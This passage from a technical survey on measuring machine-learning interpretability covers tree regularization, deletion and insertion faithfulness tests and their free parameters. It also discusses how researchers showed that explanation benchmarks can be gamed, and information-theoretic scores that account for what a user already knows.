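L1 can be more useful when the model is already a tree. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) applies it to a "soft" tree, whose tests are smooth enough to train like a neural network. As L1 shrinks weights towards zero, features drop out of the tests and some tests disappear, so the researchers can convert the result into a small ordinary tree.

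### What readers made of the trees

Ω describes the imitation tree, which does not always agree with the network. Across the tasks of Wu and colleagues, the two agreed on 81% to 93% of test cases, with the lowest agreement on predicting death in hospital. In an extended version of the work, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) argue that perfect agreement would be undesirable, because the network should be free to handle difficult cases in ways that a small tree cannot. But a user who relies on the tree will be wrong about the network in those cases.

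Neither paper reports a controlled test with readers. In 2017 the researchers showed trees to an expert on sepsis, who thought it made sense that the tree for mechanical ventilation used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital made stranger predictions, with high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it. These predictions led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

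This is some evidence that the trees help experts criticise a model, but it doesn't show how well or how quickly clinicians can predict the network's output. Wu and colleagues described trees with average paths of up to 25 tests as small enough to work through by hand, but they didn't time anyone doing it. When Lage and colleagues timed people, no single proxy accounted for the trees their search selected.

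### The constant predictor

A model that gives everyone the same answer needs no tests. Its path length is zero, the best possible score, and only the task loss rules it out. Suppose the constant predictor has a task loss of L₀, and a useful model has a task loss of L and a path length of Ω. The constant predictor wins if

λ > (L₀ − L) / Ω

With L₀ = 0.69, L = 0.40 and Ω = 10, any λ above 0.029 is too large. Wu and colleagues use far higher λ values, partly because their formula sums the loss over all training examples instead of averaging it. Doubling the size of the dataset therefore halves the weight of a given λ.

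In one experiment, they combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model of sequences, and applied the penalty only to the network. On the artificial time series with λ = 7,000, the path length was 0.000 and the AUC was 0.93591, exactly the AUC of the hidden Markov model alone, so the network had stopped contributing. A tree fitted to the hidden Markov model's own predictions had an average path length of 25.6. The combined model scored zero only because the penalty left out the hidden Markov model, which was producing the predictions.

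A network can also score zero even if its risk estimates vary. The tree imitates only the network's yes-or-no predictions, so if the estimates range from 1% to 49% and the cut-off is 50%, every prediction is "no" and the tree has no tests. The network may still rank patients well by risk, but the tree doesn't show how.

### Regional trees

A single small tree may be a poor imitation of a network that treats different kinds of patient differently. The 2019 version therefore lets users divide the inputs into regions, and fits a separate tree to the network's predictions in each. Training then reduces

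task loss + λ × the longest average path length in any region

Each region has its own estimator network, and a smooth approximation replaces the maximum. Penalising the sum over regions would be simpler, but in a toy experiment it led the network to give a whole region the same label.

In another artificial test, the correct boundary followed five rectangles side by side at different heights. The network had only 250 training points, some of them mislabeled. Path lengths in the table are averages over the five regions.

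| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Longest region only | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional versions had an advantage here because the regions provided information about the structure to be learned. On real data, nobody knows the right division. Wu and colleagues divided the intensive-care patients into three groups by severity of organ failure, and separately into five groups by care unit. They divided HIV patients into four groups by the strength of their immune systems. For four public datasets, they used a clustering algorithm to form five groups. The regional penalty gave the best predictions on all four of these datasets.

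An intensive-care doctor looked at nine of the regional trees and said the regions matched how he already thought about patients. He also suggested new regions based on both organ failure and ventilation. Adopting his suggestion would change the score of every network, including those already trained.

The bank's tree shows why. If the bank treats applicants with incomes below $30,000 as one region and everyone else as another, the first region needs no tests. In the second, three applicants need one test and two need two, for an average of 1.4. The score falls from 1.7 to 1.4, although the model is the same, because the test that places an applicant in a region no longer counts. If each input has its own region, every possible network scores zero, because a tree fitted to a single input needs no tests.

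### The free parameters of tree regularization

The table sorts the method's free parameters by their most serious effect.

| Free parameter | Most serious effect | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer counts as a step | Changes the scores only | Counting it adds one to every path |
| Reference inputs | Changes the ranking | Different cases take different paths, as with the two bank trees |
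| Pruning rule | Changes the ranking | Unpruned trees can contain tests that make no difference to the answer, and some have more than others |
| Random choices in fitting the tree | Changes the ranking | The same network can get a short tree or a long one |
| Design of the estimator | Changes the ranking | Training may favour a network whose path length the estimator has underestimated |
| Minimum number of cases per leaf | Trivial optimum | If it exceeds half the reference inputs, no tree can have a test and every network scores zero |
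| Regions | Trivial optimum | With one input per region, every network scores zero |
| λ | Trivial optimum | If it is too large, the constant predictor wins |

In the 2017 experiments, the minimum number of cases per leaf was 25 for the artificial time series, 1,000 for the hospital data and 5,000 for speech.

The estimator is unusual because researchers can check it against the true path length. In the 2019 tests, adding more examples of weights reduced its mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. Fixing the random choices used to fit the tree reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.024. Fixing them also makes the score repeatable, but a different set of random choices would have been just as valid.

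### Counting rules and features

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes four measures that need no participants:

- D is the gap in performance between an opaque model and the best transparent one. If their accuracies are 99.5% and 95.5%, someone must decide whether transparency is worth four percentage points.
- R is the number of rules in the explanation.
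- F is the number of features used to construct it.
- S is its stability, or how similar the explanations remain when the data change slightly.

For rules and features, the penalty is λ × (size − c), or zero if the size is below c. With five rules, λ = 0.005 and c = 1, the penalty is 0.02. Rosenfeld sets c to 1 by default but suggests that about 7 might suit some purposes, citing a 1956 paper on the limits of human memory.

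Researchers can choose c and λ to favour the model they prefer. Suppose model A is 92% accurate with five rules and model B is 91% accurate with two. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, A scores 0.900 and B scores 0.905. With c = 5, neither is penalised, so A scores higher. This weakens Rosenfeld's argument that a count cannot suffer from the bias of user studies, which researchers may design to confirm what they already believe. Rosenfeld also suggests using user studies to help set c and λ, but the measures were meant to avoid relying on participants.

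### Concentration of feature importance

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) scores any model using its predictions and the importance that an explanation method gives each feature. One measure compares these importances with an even spread across all features. Another, the alpha score, is the smallest share of features that accounts for 80% of the total importance. A low alpha score means a user can concentrate on a few inputs.

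The 80% is a free parameter. Suppose two models each have six features. Model A's importances are 0.5, 0.3 and four of 0.05, while model B's are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and two zeros. At 80%, A needs two features and B needs three, but at 90%, A needs four and B still needs three. Adding useless features also improves the score, because two features out of twelve is a smaller share than two out of six.

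Munoz and colleagues also measure how often a model's average prediction changes direction as one feature increases (the fluctuation ratio), and how often a three-level decision tree reproduces the model's predictions. The table shows their results for predicting income from census data. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees, while logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the features.

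| Model | Features needed for 80% of importance | Fluctuation ratio | Agreement with small tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 8.3% | 0.206 | 87.6% |
| Random forest | 12.5% | 0.170 | 85.6% |
| Logistic regression | 12.5% | 0.000 | 89.5% |
| Neural network | 20.8% | 0.029 | 86.5% |

XGBoost looks the most explainable by the first measure because it relies on few features, and the least explainable by the second because it uses them in complicated ways. It suits a user who only wants to know which features to look at. A user who wants to predict what happens when a feature changes would do better with logistic regression.

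### Recent searches for small models

Much recent work searches for small trees directly. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) studies how accurate a tree can be with a fixed limit on its number of leaves. Users can set this limit more easily than λ because they only need to say how much they can read, not how much accuracy they would give up for each leaf removed.

Other researchers look for all trees nearly as good as the best one. Examples in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) show that trees of different sizes can have similar total scores once the penalty is included. Users can then choose among them based on qualities the count doesn't measure. Users still have to decide how close to the best a tree must be, and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) also requires a maximum depth.

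*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at users such as clinicians who need to find high-risk patients first. It penalises branching nodes, where both answers to a test lead to further tests. The bank's first tree has none and its second has one, so the first tree scores better on this count, even though it is deeper. A heavy penalty generally led to fewer tests for positive cases but more errors overall.

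On one standard test problem, Monks2, the heavy penalty produced trees that used an average of 0.47 tests on positive cases and missed 94% of them. Any tree that contains a test uses at least one on every case, so some of these trees must have had no tests and predicted the same class for every case. The average error was 41.8% with the heavy penalty and 44.1% with a light one, a difference well within the margin of error. The task loss did not prevent this because the more complicated trees were no more accurate.

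In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a count to measure complexity in transformers, the type of network behind language models. They forced most weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task, called a circuit, and counted its connections. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same overall performance.

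This count has free parameters too, including the choice of tasks, what replaces the deleted parts, and how well the circuit must perform. The performance requirement rules out an empty circuit. The assumed user is a researcher with plenty of time, since each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, took about a day to interpret. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

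Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy, and they tested their understanding of one circuit more directly. The circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the preceding text. They therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model and ordinary transformers of similar ability all made this mistake.

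## Scores that change the input and watch the output

If an explanation correctly identifies the parts of an input that matter, removing them should change the model's output. The deletion test uses this idea to measure faithfulness. For an image classifier, it works like this:

1. Rank the pixels by the importance the explanation gives them, and divide them into groups in that order.
2. Replace the most important group with something that should carry no information, such as black, and record the model's confidence in its original answer.
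3. Replace the next group as well, and continue until nothing is left of the image.
4. Plot the confidence after each step and reduce the curve to one number, usually the area under it.

A good explanation should make confidence fall early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test instead starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

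The evaluator has to choose replacement values, and in effect this means choosing what the user wants to compare the input with, even though the formula for the area has no term for a user. For example, the model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ gives an output of 7 for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2. The last two columns show the sum of the outputs after each step, as a simple measure of the area.

| Replacement values | Drop from replacing x₁ | Drop from replacing x₂ | Area with x₁ first | Area with x₂ first |
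|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

An explanation that ranks x₂ first scores better with zeros, while one that ranks x₁ first scores better with the other values. Suppose f is a credit score, x₁ is the number of loans an applicant has repaid and x₂ is their years in the same job. Both rankings are correct, but for different comparisons. The first row compares the applicant with someone who has no record at all, and the second compares them with, say, a typical applicant, who has repaid no loans and has been in the job for 18 months.

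In any linear model, replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The best ranking puts the largest drops first, because an early drop lowers the curve at every later step too. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that with zeros the best ranking is by wᵢxᵢ, which several attribution methods produce for linear models. Other methods rank by wᵢ alone, which is best if the test lowers every feature by the same amount. Picard and colleagues say that ranking by wᵢ is also best if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1. But such noise increases features on average, so this ranking would give the largest area, the worst score. In all these cases, a method can win because it happens to make the same comparison as the test.

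### Eighteen ways to run one test

Wickstrøm and colleagues describe four settings that an evaluator must choose:

- The size of each group. Small groups take more computing time, and changing only a few pixels can confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Large groups give a coarse curve.
- The replacement. Black can work for photographs, but it may change nothing in an image with a black background.
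- The summary of the curve. Some researchers use the area. Others use the correlation between the model's outputs and the total importance of each group.
- Normalisation, or whether to rescale the importance values, since attribution methods produce values in very different ranges.

They kept the area as the summary and searched the 18 combinations of three group sizes, three replacements (two kinds of random noise, and blurring) and normalisation on or off. Their four datasets contain small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), and larger photographs (ImageNet). They tested three attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output back through the network. Saliency measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Kernel SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution by removing pixels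 in many combinations.

The first kind of manipulation is choosing the settings that give one method its best score. This cut the scores by 66% to 82%, depending on the method and dataset. Some of this improvement means little, because the area appears to be a sum over steps, so doubling the group size halves the number of steps and roughly halves every score.

The second kind looks for the settings that give one method the largest advantage over the other two. In the earlier MNIST comparison, which used the usual settings, LRP came last, with 25.19 against 20.23 and 23.94 for the other two methods. With settings chosen to favour it, LRP came first because its score worsened less, to 37.79, while saliency's rose to 46.23 and Kernel SHAP's to 50.77.

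The table shows which method came first on each dataset.

| Dataset | Usual settings | Settings chosen for LRP | Settings chosen for saliency | Settings chosen for Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

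Any of the three methods could rank first on the X-rays, depending on the settings. The ImageNet rankings were harder to change, but the settings chosen for Kernel SHAP reduced saliency's lead over that method from about 3% to 0.6%.

### Averaging the ranks

To address this, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the three methods under all 18 combinations of settings, from 0 for the best to 2 for the worst. They divide each rank by the number of methods and average the results. A method that always ranks first scores 0, and one ranked at random would average 0.33.

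| Dataset | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Saliency has the worst average rank on every dataset, although it came first on three of them with the usual settings. Its average rank on ImageNet also suggests that the rankings there were less stable than the manipulation made them look. That average would be 0 if saliency had come first under every setting, so some settings must have put it second or last. The search could miss these settings because it was designed to find large differences in score, not changes in order.

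Rank averaging makes it harder for an evaluator to pick a convenient result, but it requires running all 18 tests on each method, and every new setting multiplies the work. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared, and averaging over datasets can hide a method's failure on one of them.

The evaluator must still decide which settings to include. Suppose explanation A ranks above B with two kinds of noise, and B ranks above A with blurring. A then has the better average rank. If the evaluator adds two more kinds of blurring and B ranks above A with both, B has the better average rank. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen set of settings could make manipulation easier.

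### Images unlike the training data

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods using 11 replacements. The ranking depended heavily on the replacement in the deletion test and was more stable in the insertion test, but they argue that this stability is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score builds up while the image is still too heavily altered to resemble the training images. The test may therefore favor methods that quickly make the image look normal. The deletion test has less of this problem, because most of its score builds up while the image still looks fairly normal.

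Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable result. Picard and colleagues found that this combined score still depended on the replacement.

They also found that, among the usual replacements, those that removed more information made the images less natural. Filling the gap with realistic generated content does not solve this. Their example is a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow and an image generator fills the gap with more snow, the network's confidence stays high and a correct explanation gets a bad score.

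One solution is to generate, for each network, an image that produces no activity just before the final layer, and to take the replacement pixels from it. This removed more information for a given loss of naturalness. But the replacement pixels then differ between networks, so a difference between two networks' scores may come partly from the pixels used.

### Sufficient or necessary

Even with a fixed replacement for removed input, evaluators can test different properties of an explanation. Two common scores for text models start from the words an explanation highlights. Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when only those words are kept, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those words are removed, so a large one is good.

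Suppose a model is 90% confident that the review "great, not boring" is positive. The other figures are invented too.

| Highlighted word | Confidence with only that word | Confidence without it | Loss for sufficiency | Loss for comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 90% | 80% | 0 | 10 |
| not | 40% | 50% | 50 | 40 |

As an explanation, "great" scores better on sufficiency and "not" scores better on comprehensiveness. Sufficiency suits a user who wants to know what evidence was enough for the answer, while comprehensiveness suits one who wants to know what the answer depended on.

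Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two scores can reverse each other's rankings. They prove the same for each of these scores paired with a third, infidelity, which measures how well the importance values predict the size of the change in output. Each score depends on choices about what to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators should justify these choices by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

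Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons and found that the context justified some of its choices but left others open. For a rejected applicant, choosing settings to suit the context makes more sense than averaging over all settings, because an explanation can get a high average by doing well in comparisons that don't matter to the applicant. It also requires more judgement, which an evaluator could use to defend a convenient choice.

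### Testing the tests

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, present MetaQuantus, a method for checking whether the scores are reliable. It first changes the image or the network too little to affect the prediction. A reliable score should barely change and should keep the attribution methods in the same order. MetaQuantus then makes a change large enough to alter the prediction. The scores should now change and get worse. MetaQuantus rates these four behaviours from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings.

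Hedström and colleagues tested ten scores on ImageNet and averaged each score's results across several criteria. Pixel-flipping, a version of the deletion test, had the highest average, at 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which uses correlation instead of area, had the lowest, at 0.480, even though researchers use both to measure the same property. After a small change, an explanation method kept its rank about 71% of the time with pixel-flipping and about 34% of the time with faithfulness correlation. Ranking the three methods at random would have kept a method's rank a third of the time, about as often as faithfulness correlation did.

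MetaQuantus can help evaluators reject settings that give erratic results. But as Hedström and colleagues point out, a reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. A deletion test that uses zeros and one that uses average values could both pass, and the evaluator would still have to choose between them. MetaQuantus also has free parameters, including the size of the changes and the equal weighting of the four ratings.

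*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several scores and reporting where they disagree, because the method that ranks highest on one score often ranks lowest on another.

### Training an explainer on the score

The replacement also matters when researchers use a faithfulness score in training. One approach is to leave the original model unchanged and train a second network, the explainer, to produce heatmaps of important pixels. Suppose the explainer gives feature i a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the feature to keep. The model then receives

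mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)rᵢ

For a linear model, increasing mᵢ raises the output at a rate of wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which equals the drop in the deletion test. In the earlier example, the rates are 3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂ when the replacement values are zeros, but 3 and 1 with the other replacement. The training signal therefore favours x₂ with zeros and x₁ with the other replacement.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train an explainer directly on the insertion test. Computing the whole curve for every image would take too long, so they pick a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked pixels and replace the rest. The explainer's reward is the original model's confidence in its original answer. Over many values of k, these rewards give an estimate of the area under the curve. As with path length in tree regularization, the exact score gives no usable training signal,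 so they add random noise and use a smooth approximation.

This method needs no penalty weight for the size of the highlighted region, because k covers every size. But every k is equally likely, so the result for the top 90% of pixels counts as much as the result for the top 1%. A user who looks only at the brightest spot would want more weight on small values of k.

The explainer had the highest average score (insertion area minus deletion area) of nine methods, at 0.494 against 0.455 for the next best. It came first on three of the four networks and fifth on the other. Møller and colleagues also tried three replacements in the test for one network.

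| Replacement in the test | Trained explainer | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blurring | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The ranking stayed the same, which is encouraging, but training had used the same three kinds of replacement, chosen at random for each image, so the result is weak evidence of how the explainer would do with a new kind.

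### What enters the gradient

In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) propose a score that rewards a heatmap for highlighting a region that is sufficient, necessary and small. A pixel counts as highlighted if its heatmap value is above a threshold. The score is

½ × [(A − B) + (C − D)] − highlighted share of the image

A is the model's accuracy when given only the highlighted pixels, and B is its accuracy when given only the others. C is its average accuracy as the test reveals the highlighted pixels in order of importance, and D is its average accuracy as the test hides them.

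The threshold makes this score hard to train on, so Singh and colleagues use a smooth substitute. Their explainer, LAX, minimises

prediction loss on the masked image + λ × entropy of the heatmap

Computing the entropy requires converting the heatmap into shares that add up to 1. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. The substitute rewards sufficiency and a concentrated heatmap but omits necessity, so a heatmap scores no higher if the model fails when the highlighted region is hidden.

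Several settings affect the gradient, which is the training signal that tells the explainer how to change.

| Setting | Choice | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ | 5 for digits and birds, 2 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A higher value makes concentration count for more |
| Temperature t | 0.5 | Affects how much of the image the explainer highlights |
| Replacement | Multiply each pixel by its heatmap value | Pixels fade towards zero, and a pixel already at zero gives no signal from the prediction loss |
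| Resolution | 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 cells | The explainer cannot separate details within a cell |
| Target answer | The correct label | The heatmap should help the model answer correctly |

The temperature, used in converting the heatmap into shares, has a less obvious effect. If a heatmap contains only zeros and ones, its entropy is lowest when the share of ones is

(a / (t(a − 1)) − 1) / (a − 1), where a = e^(1/t)

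This is 34% for t = 1, 21% for t = 0.5 and 6% for t = 0.25. With t = 0.5, LAX highlighted an average of 20.5% of each digit image. The size of the highlighted region may therefore depend as much on the temperature as on the size of the digits.

The choice of target answer matters when the model is wrong. An engineer investigating an error wants to know what led to the wrong answer, but LAX learns to highlight whatever would have led to the right one. Møller and colleagues avoid this problem by using the model's own answer as the target.

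The threshold doesn't enter the gradient, but it affects the final score. Singh and colleagues recommend trying different values and keeping the one that gives the highest score. Wickstrøm and colleagues use the same kind of search to show how an evaluator can manipulate a result.

On the digits, LAX scored 0.582 and the best existing method scored 0.128. LAX also did best on the standard insertion and deletion tests. The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear:

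| Measure | LAX | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.739 | 0.637 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.581 | 0.384 |
| New score before the size penalty | 0.345 | 0.374 |
| Highlighted share of the image | 0.337 | 0.599 |
| New score | 0.007 | −0.225 |

Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, did better than LAX before the size penalty, so LAX scored better after it only because it highlighted less of the image. Singh and colleagues suggest that many of these photographs contain more than one informative region, so the model can still succeed when one is removed. Training without a necessity term could also explain the poor deletion result.

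### Higher scores without better explanations

If the model itself can change, there is a much easier way to raise its faithfulness score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited the fact that a text with missing words looks different from a complete one. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was a complete text, only the highlighted words, or a text with those words removed. They then combined it with an ordinary model:

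- For a complete text, the system gives the ordinary model's answer.
- For highlighted words alone, it reports 100% confidence in the original answer.
- For a text without the highlighted words, it reports 0% confidence in that answer.

The predictions and explanations for complete texts stay the same, but the scores rise sharply. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) on film reviews.

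| Source of the highlighted words | Ordinary model | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (weights inside the network) | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real explanation did without it. Comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.63 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

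Hsia and colleagues built this system deliberately, so their experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce the same behaviour. But training a model to increase comprehensiveness would reward it for losing confidence whenever any words are missing. The task loss would not prevent this trivial optimum, because it depends only on complete texts. Møller and colleagues and Singh and colleagues rule out this particular trick by leaving the original model unchanged.

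A second trick works even with an unchanged model. Earlier researchers had proposed EVAL-X to catch explanations that merely signal the answer. It is a separate model that tries to predict the correct label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues took the original model's answer and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that answer in the training data. With 100 words, EVAL-X was 92.4% accurate, close to the original model's 92.5%. The highlighted words revealed the model's answer but not how the model had reached it. This kind of leak can also affect simulation tests.

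An explainer trained on a faithfulness score might learn something similar by highlighting typical features of the predicted class. Møller and colleagues checked for one version of this problem by scrambling the original model's weights. The heatmaps changed almost completely, so the explainer was not just outlining the main object in each image. Their explainer also did well on a measure it had not trained on, the smallest share of the image that must be replaced to change the model's answer. For one network this was 16.8%, against 24.2% for RISE. That measure is still a deletion test, and it replaced parts of the image with zeros, which was also one of the replacements used in training.

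Hsia and colleagues argue that a score is a useful target only if improving it requires real progress. Their example is the error rate on ImageNet, which researchers could lower only by building better vision systems. For a faithfulness score, a stronger check would be to train with some replacements, test with others, and see whether the new heatmaps help people predict the model's answers or find its mistakes.

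## Scores that depend on what the user already knows

A deletion test gives an explanation the same score whether the reader is the engineer who built the model or an applicant who has never seen it. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, can be used to score an explanation by how much it adds to the reader's knowledge.

### Entropy and conditional mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome. It is usually given in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The formula is

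H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of each possible outcome y. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants only if their income is high and their debts are low. Half of all applicants pass each test, independently of the other. The model then approves one applicant in four, and the entropy of its decision is 0.81 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y | U), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once someone knows U. For example, a loan officer who knows applicants' incomes might be certain of rejection for half of them, while approval and rejection are equally likely for the other half. The conditional entropy is then 0.5 bits.

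Conditional mutual information is how much further the uncertainty falls when the same person also learns E:

I(E; Y | U) = H(Y | U) − H(Y | U, E)

Learning the applicant's debts removes the officer's remaining 0.5 bits of uncertainty. For someone who knows nothing about the applicant, it removes only 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. Prior knowledge can therefore make an explanation more informative as well as less.

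### One explanation, two users

Jung and Nardelli use this formula to score explanations. Each data point has features x, a prediction ŷ that the model calculates from them, and a user signal u. The signal might be the user's own rough forecast based on a few familiar features, or something the user notices, such as the spacing of the eyes in a photograph of a face. An explanation e is worth

I(e; ŷ | u)

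which is the uncertainty about the prediction that it removes for that user, averaged over data points.

Suppose the model is ŷ = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. User A knows x₁ and user B knows x₂. With normal distributions, the value of an explanation depends only on the variance of ŷ before and after the user receives it:

I(e; ŷ | u) = ½ log₂ (variance before / variance after)

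A is uncertain only about x₂ + x₃, which has a variance of 2. Learning x₁ doesn't change this variance, but learning either x₂ or x₃ cuts it to 1, which provides ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits of information. B is uncertain about 2x₁ + x₃, which has a variance of 5. Learning x₁ cuts this to 1, which provides ½ log₂ 5, or about 1.16 bits.

| Feature revealed | Value to A | Value to B | Value to someone who knows none of them |
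|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| x₂ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 |
| x₃ | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A score that leaves out the user signal uses the last column, so it selects x₁ for everyone, including A. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a score of this kind, which measures what fraction of the uncertainty about a binary label the highlighted words remove.

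### Finding the best explanation by regression

With many features, someone has to search for the best explanation. Jung and Nardelli consider explanations that reveal at most s features. The variance before the explanation is the same for every candidate, so the best set of features is the one that leaves the least variance afterwards. In the normal case, that remaining variance equals the smallest average squared error that a formula of this form can achieve:

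ŷ ≈ αu + Σ βᵢxᵢ

The sum covers only the revealed features. The problem has become a sparse regression, which means fitting a linear formula with few features. The algorithm works like this:

1. Collect a sample of data points with the model's predictions, and ask the user for a signal u for each one.
2. Find the values of α and β that minimise the total squared error, with no more than s of the β coefficients different from zero.
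3. Use the features with nonzero coefficients as the explanation.

The limit applies to β but not to α, so the formula can use the user's knowledge without it counting toward the limit. For user A, α = 2 already accounts for x₁, so there is no reason to include x₁ again in the regression.

Checking every set of features soon becomes impractical, since 100 features with a limit of five give about 75 million sets of five alone. Jung and Nardelli therefore suggest the Lasso, which replaces the limit with an L1 penalty, weighted by γ, on the size of the β coefficients. The Lasso often selects the same features as the full search if the features are only weakly correlated with each other and with u.

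The two versions can still give different explanations. If the Lasso in the example uses the average squared error, B's explanation contains x₁ and x₃ when γ is below 2, and only x₁ when γ is between 2 and 4. A's explanation contains both x₂ and x₃ when γ is below 2, and no features when γ is above 2. A limit of one feature would give A either x₂ or x₃, with no reason to prefer one to the other.

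### What someone must choose first

The user signal is the hardest free parameter to set. It is a single number, so a user who knows several things has to combine them. If a user knows both x₁ and x₂ and gives their sum as the signal, the variance of ŷ given that sum is 1.5, and learning x₁ cuts it to 1. The explanation therefore scores 0.29 bits for revealing something the user already knew. If the user gives 2x₁ + x₂ instead, the explanation correctly scores 0 bits for revealing x₁.

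Jung and Nardelli tested their algorithm by predicting the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels. They used the average brightness of those nearby pixels as the user signal, rather than collecting one from people. They thought someone with experience of image processing might consider this average a reasonable summary. The experiment can show that the algorithm runs, but not that the signal represents what a user knows.

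Whoever computes the score must also choose which explanations to allow. Jung and Nardelli say that an explanation could be an average of related features. A could work out the prediction exactly from the average of x₂ and x₃, but not from either feature alone. Repeating the prediction would also remove all uncertainty, for any user. The formula does not exclude this trivial optimum, so the list of allowed explanations must exclude it.

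The limit on features also needs a justification. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* justifies its limit by the capacity of short-term memory, as Rosenfeld did, but cites a later estimate of three to five items as well as the usual seven. Its findings were consistent whether three or nine words were highlighted. The limit matters more in the example here, where A gains 0.5 bits from one feature but can work out the prediction exactly from two.

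An exact answer has infinite value when the prediction can be any number, because it reduces the variance to zero. The evaluator can avoid this by deciding how precisely the prediction needs to be known. Telling A the same two facts, x₂ and x₃, is worth 3.83 bits if the prediction includes a measurement error with a variance of 0.01, and 7.14 bits if the error variance is 0.0001.

The assumed distribution can change which explanation is best. If x₁ had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, as it might among applicants with similar incomes, it would be worth 0.24 bits to B, while x₃ would be worth 0.90. The assumption of normality matters too. A model might flag blood pressure that is either too high or too low, so that ŷ = x₁². Knowing x₁ would then determine the prediction, but a linear regression would show no relationship between the two, so x₁ would be given no value.

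### Users who do not use everything they see

Scores based on conditional mutual information account for facts a user doesn't know, but they rely on the assumption that the user reasons perfectly. When B learns x₁, the score is calculated as if B knows that x₁ counts double in the model and can combine it with everything else B knows. Jung and Nardelli introduce their method by noting that a linear model with few features may be clear to someone trained in machine learning but opaque to someone who isn't. Yet those two people would get the same score if they gave the same user signals.

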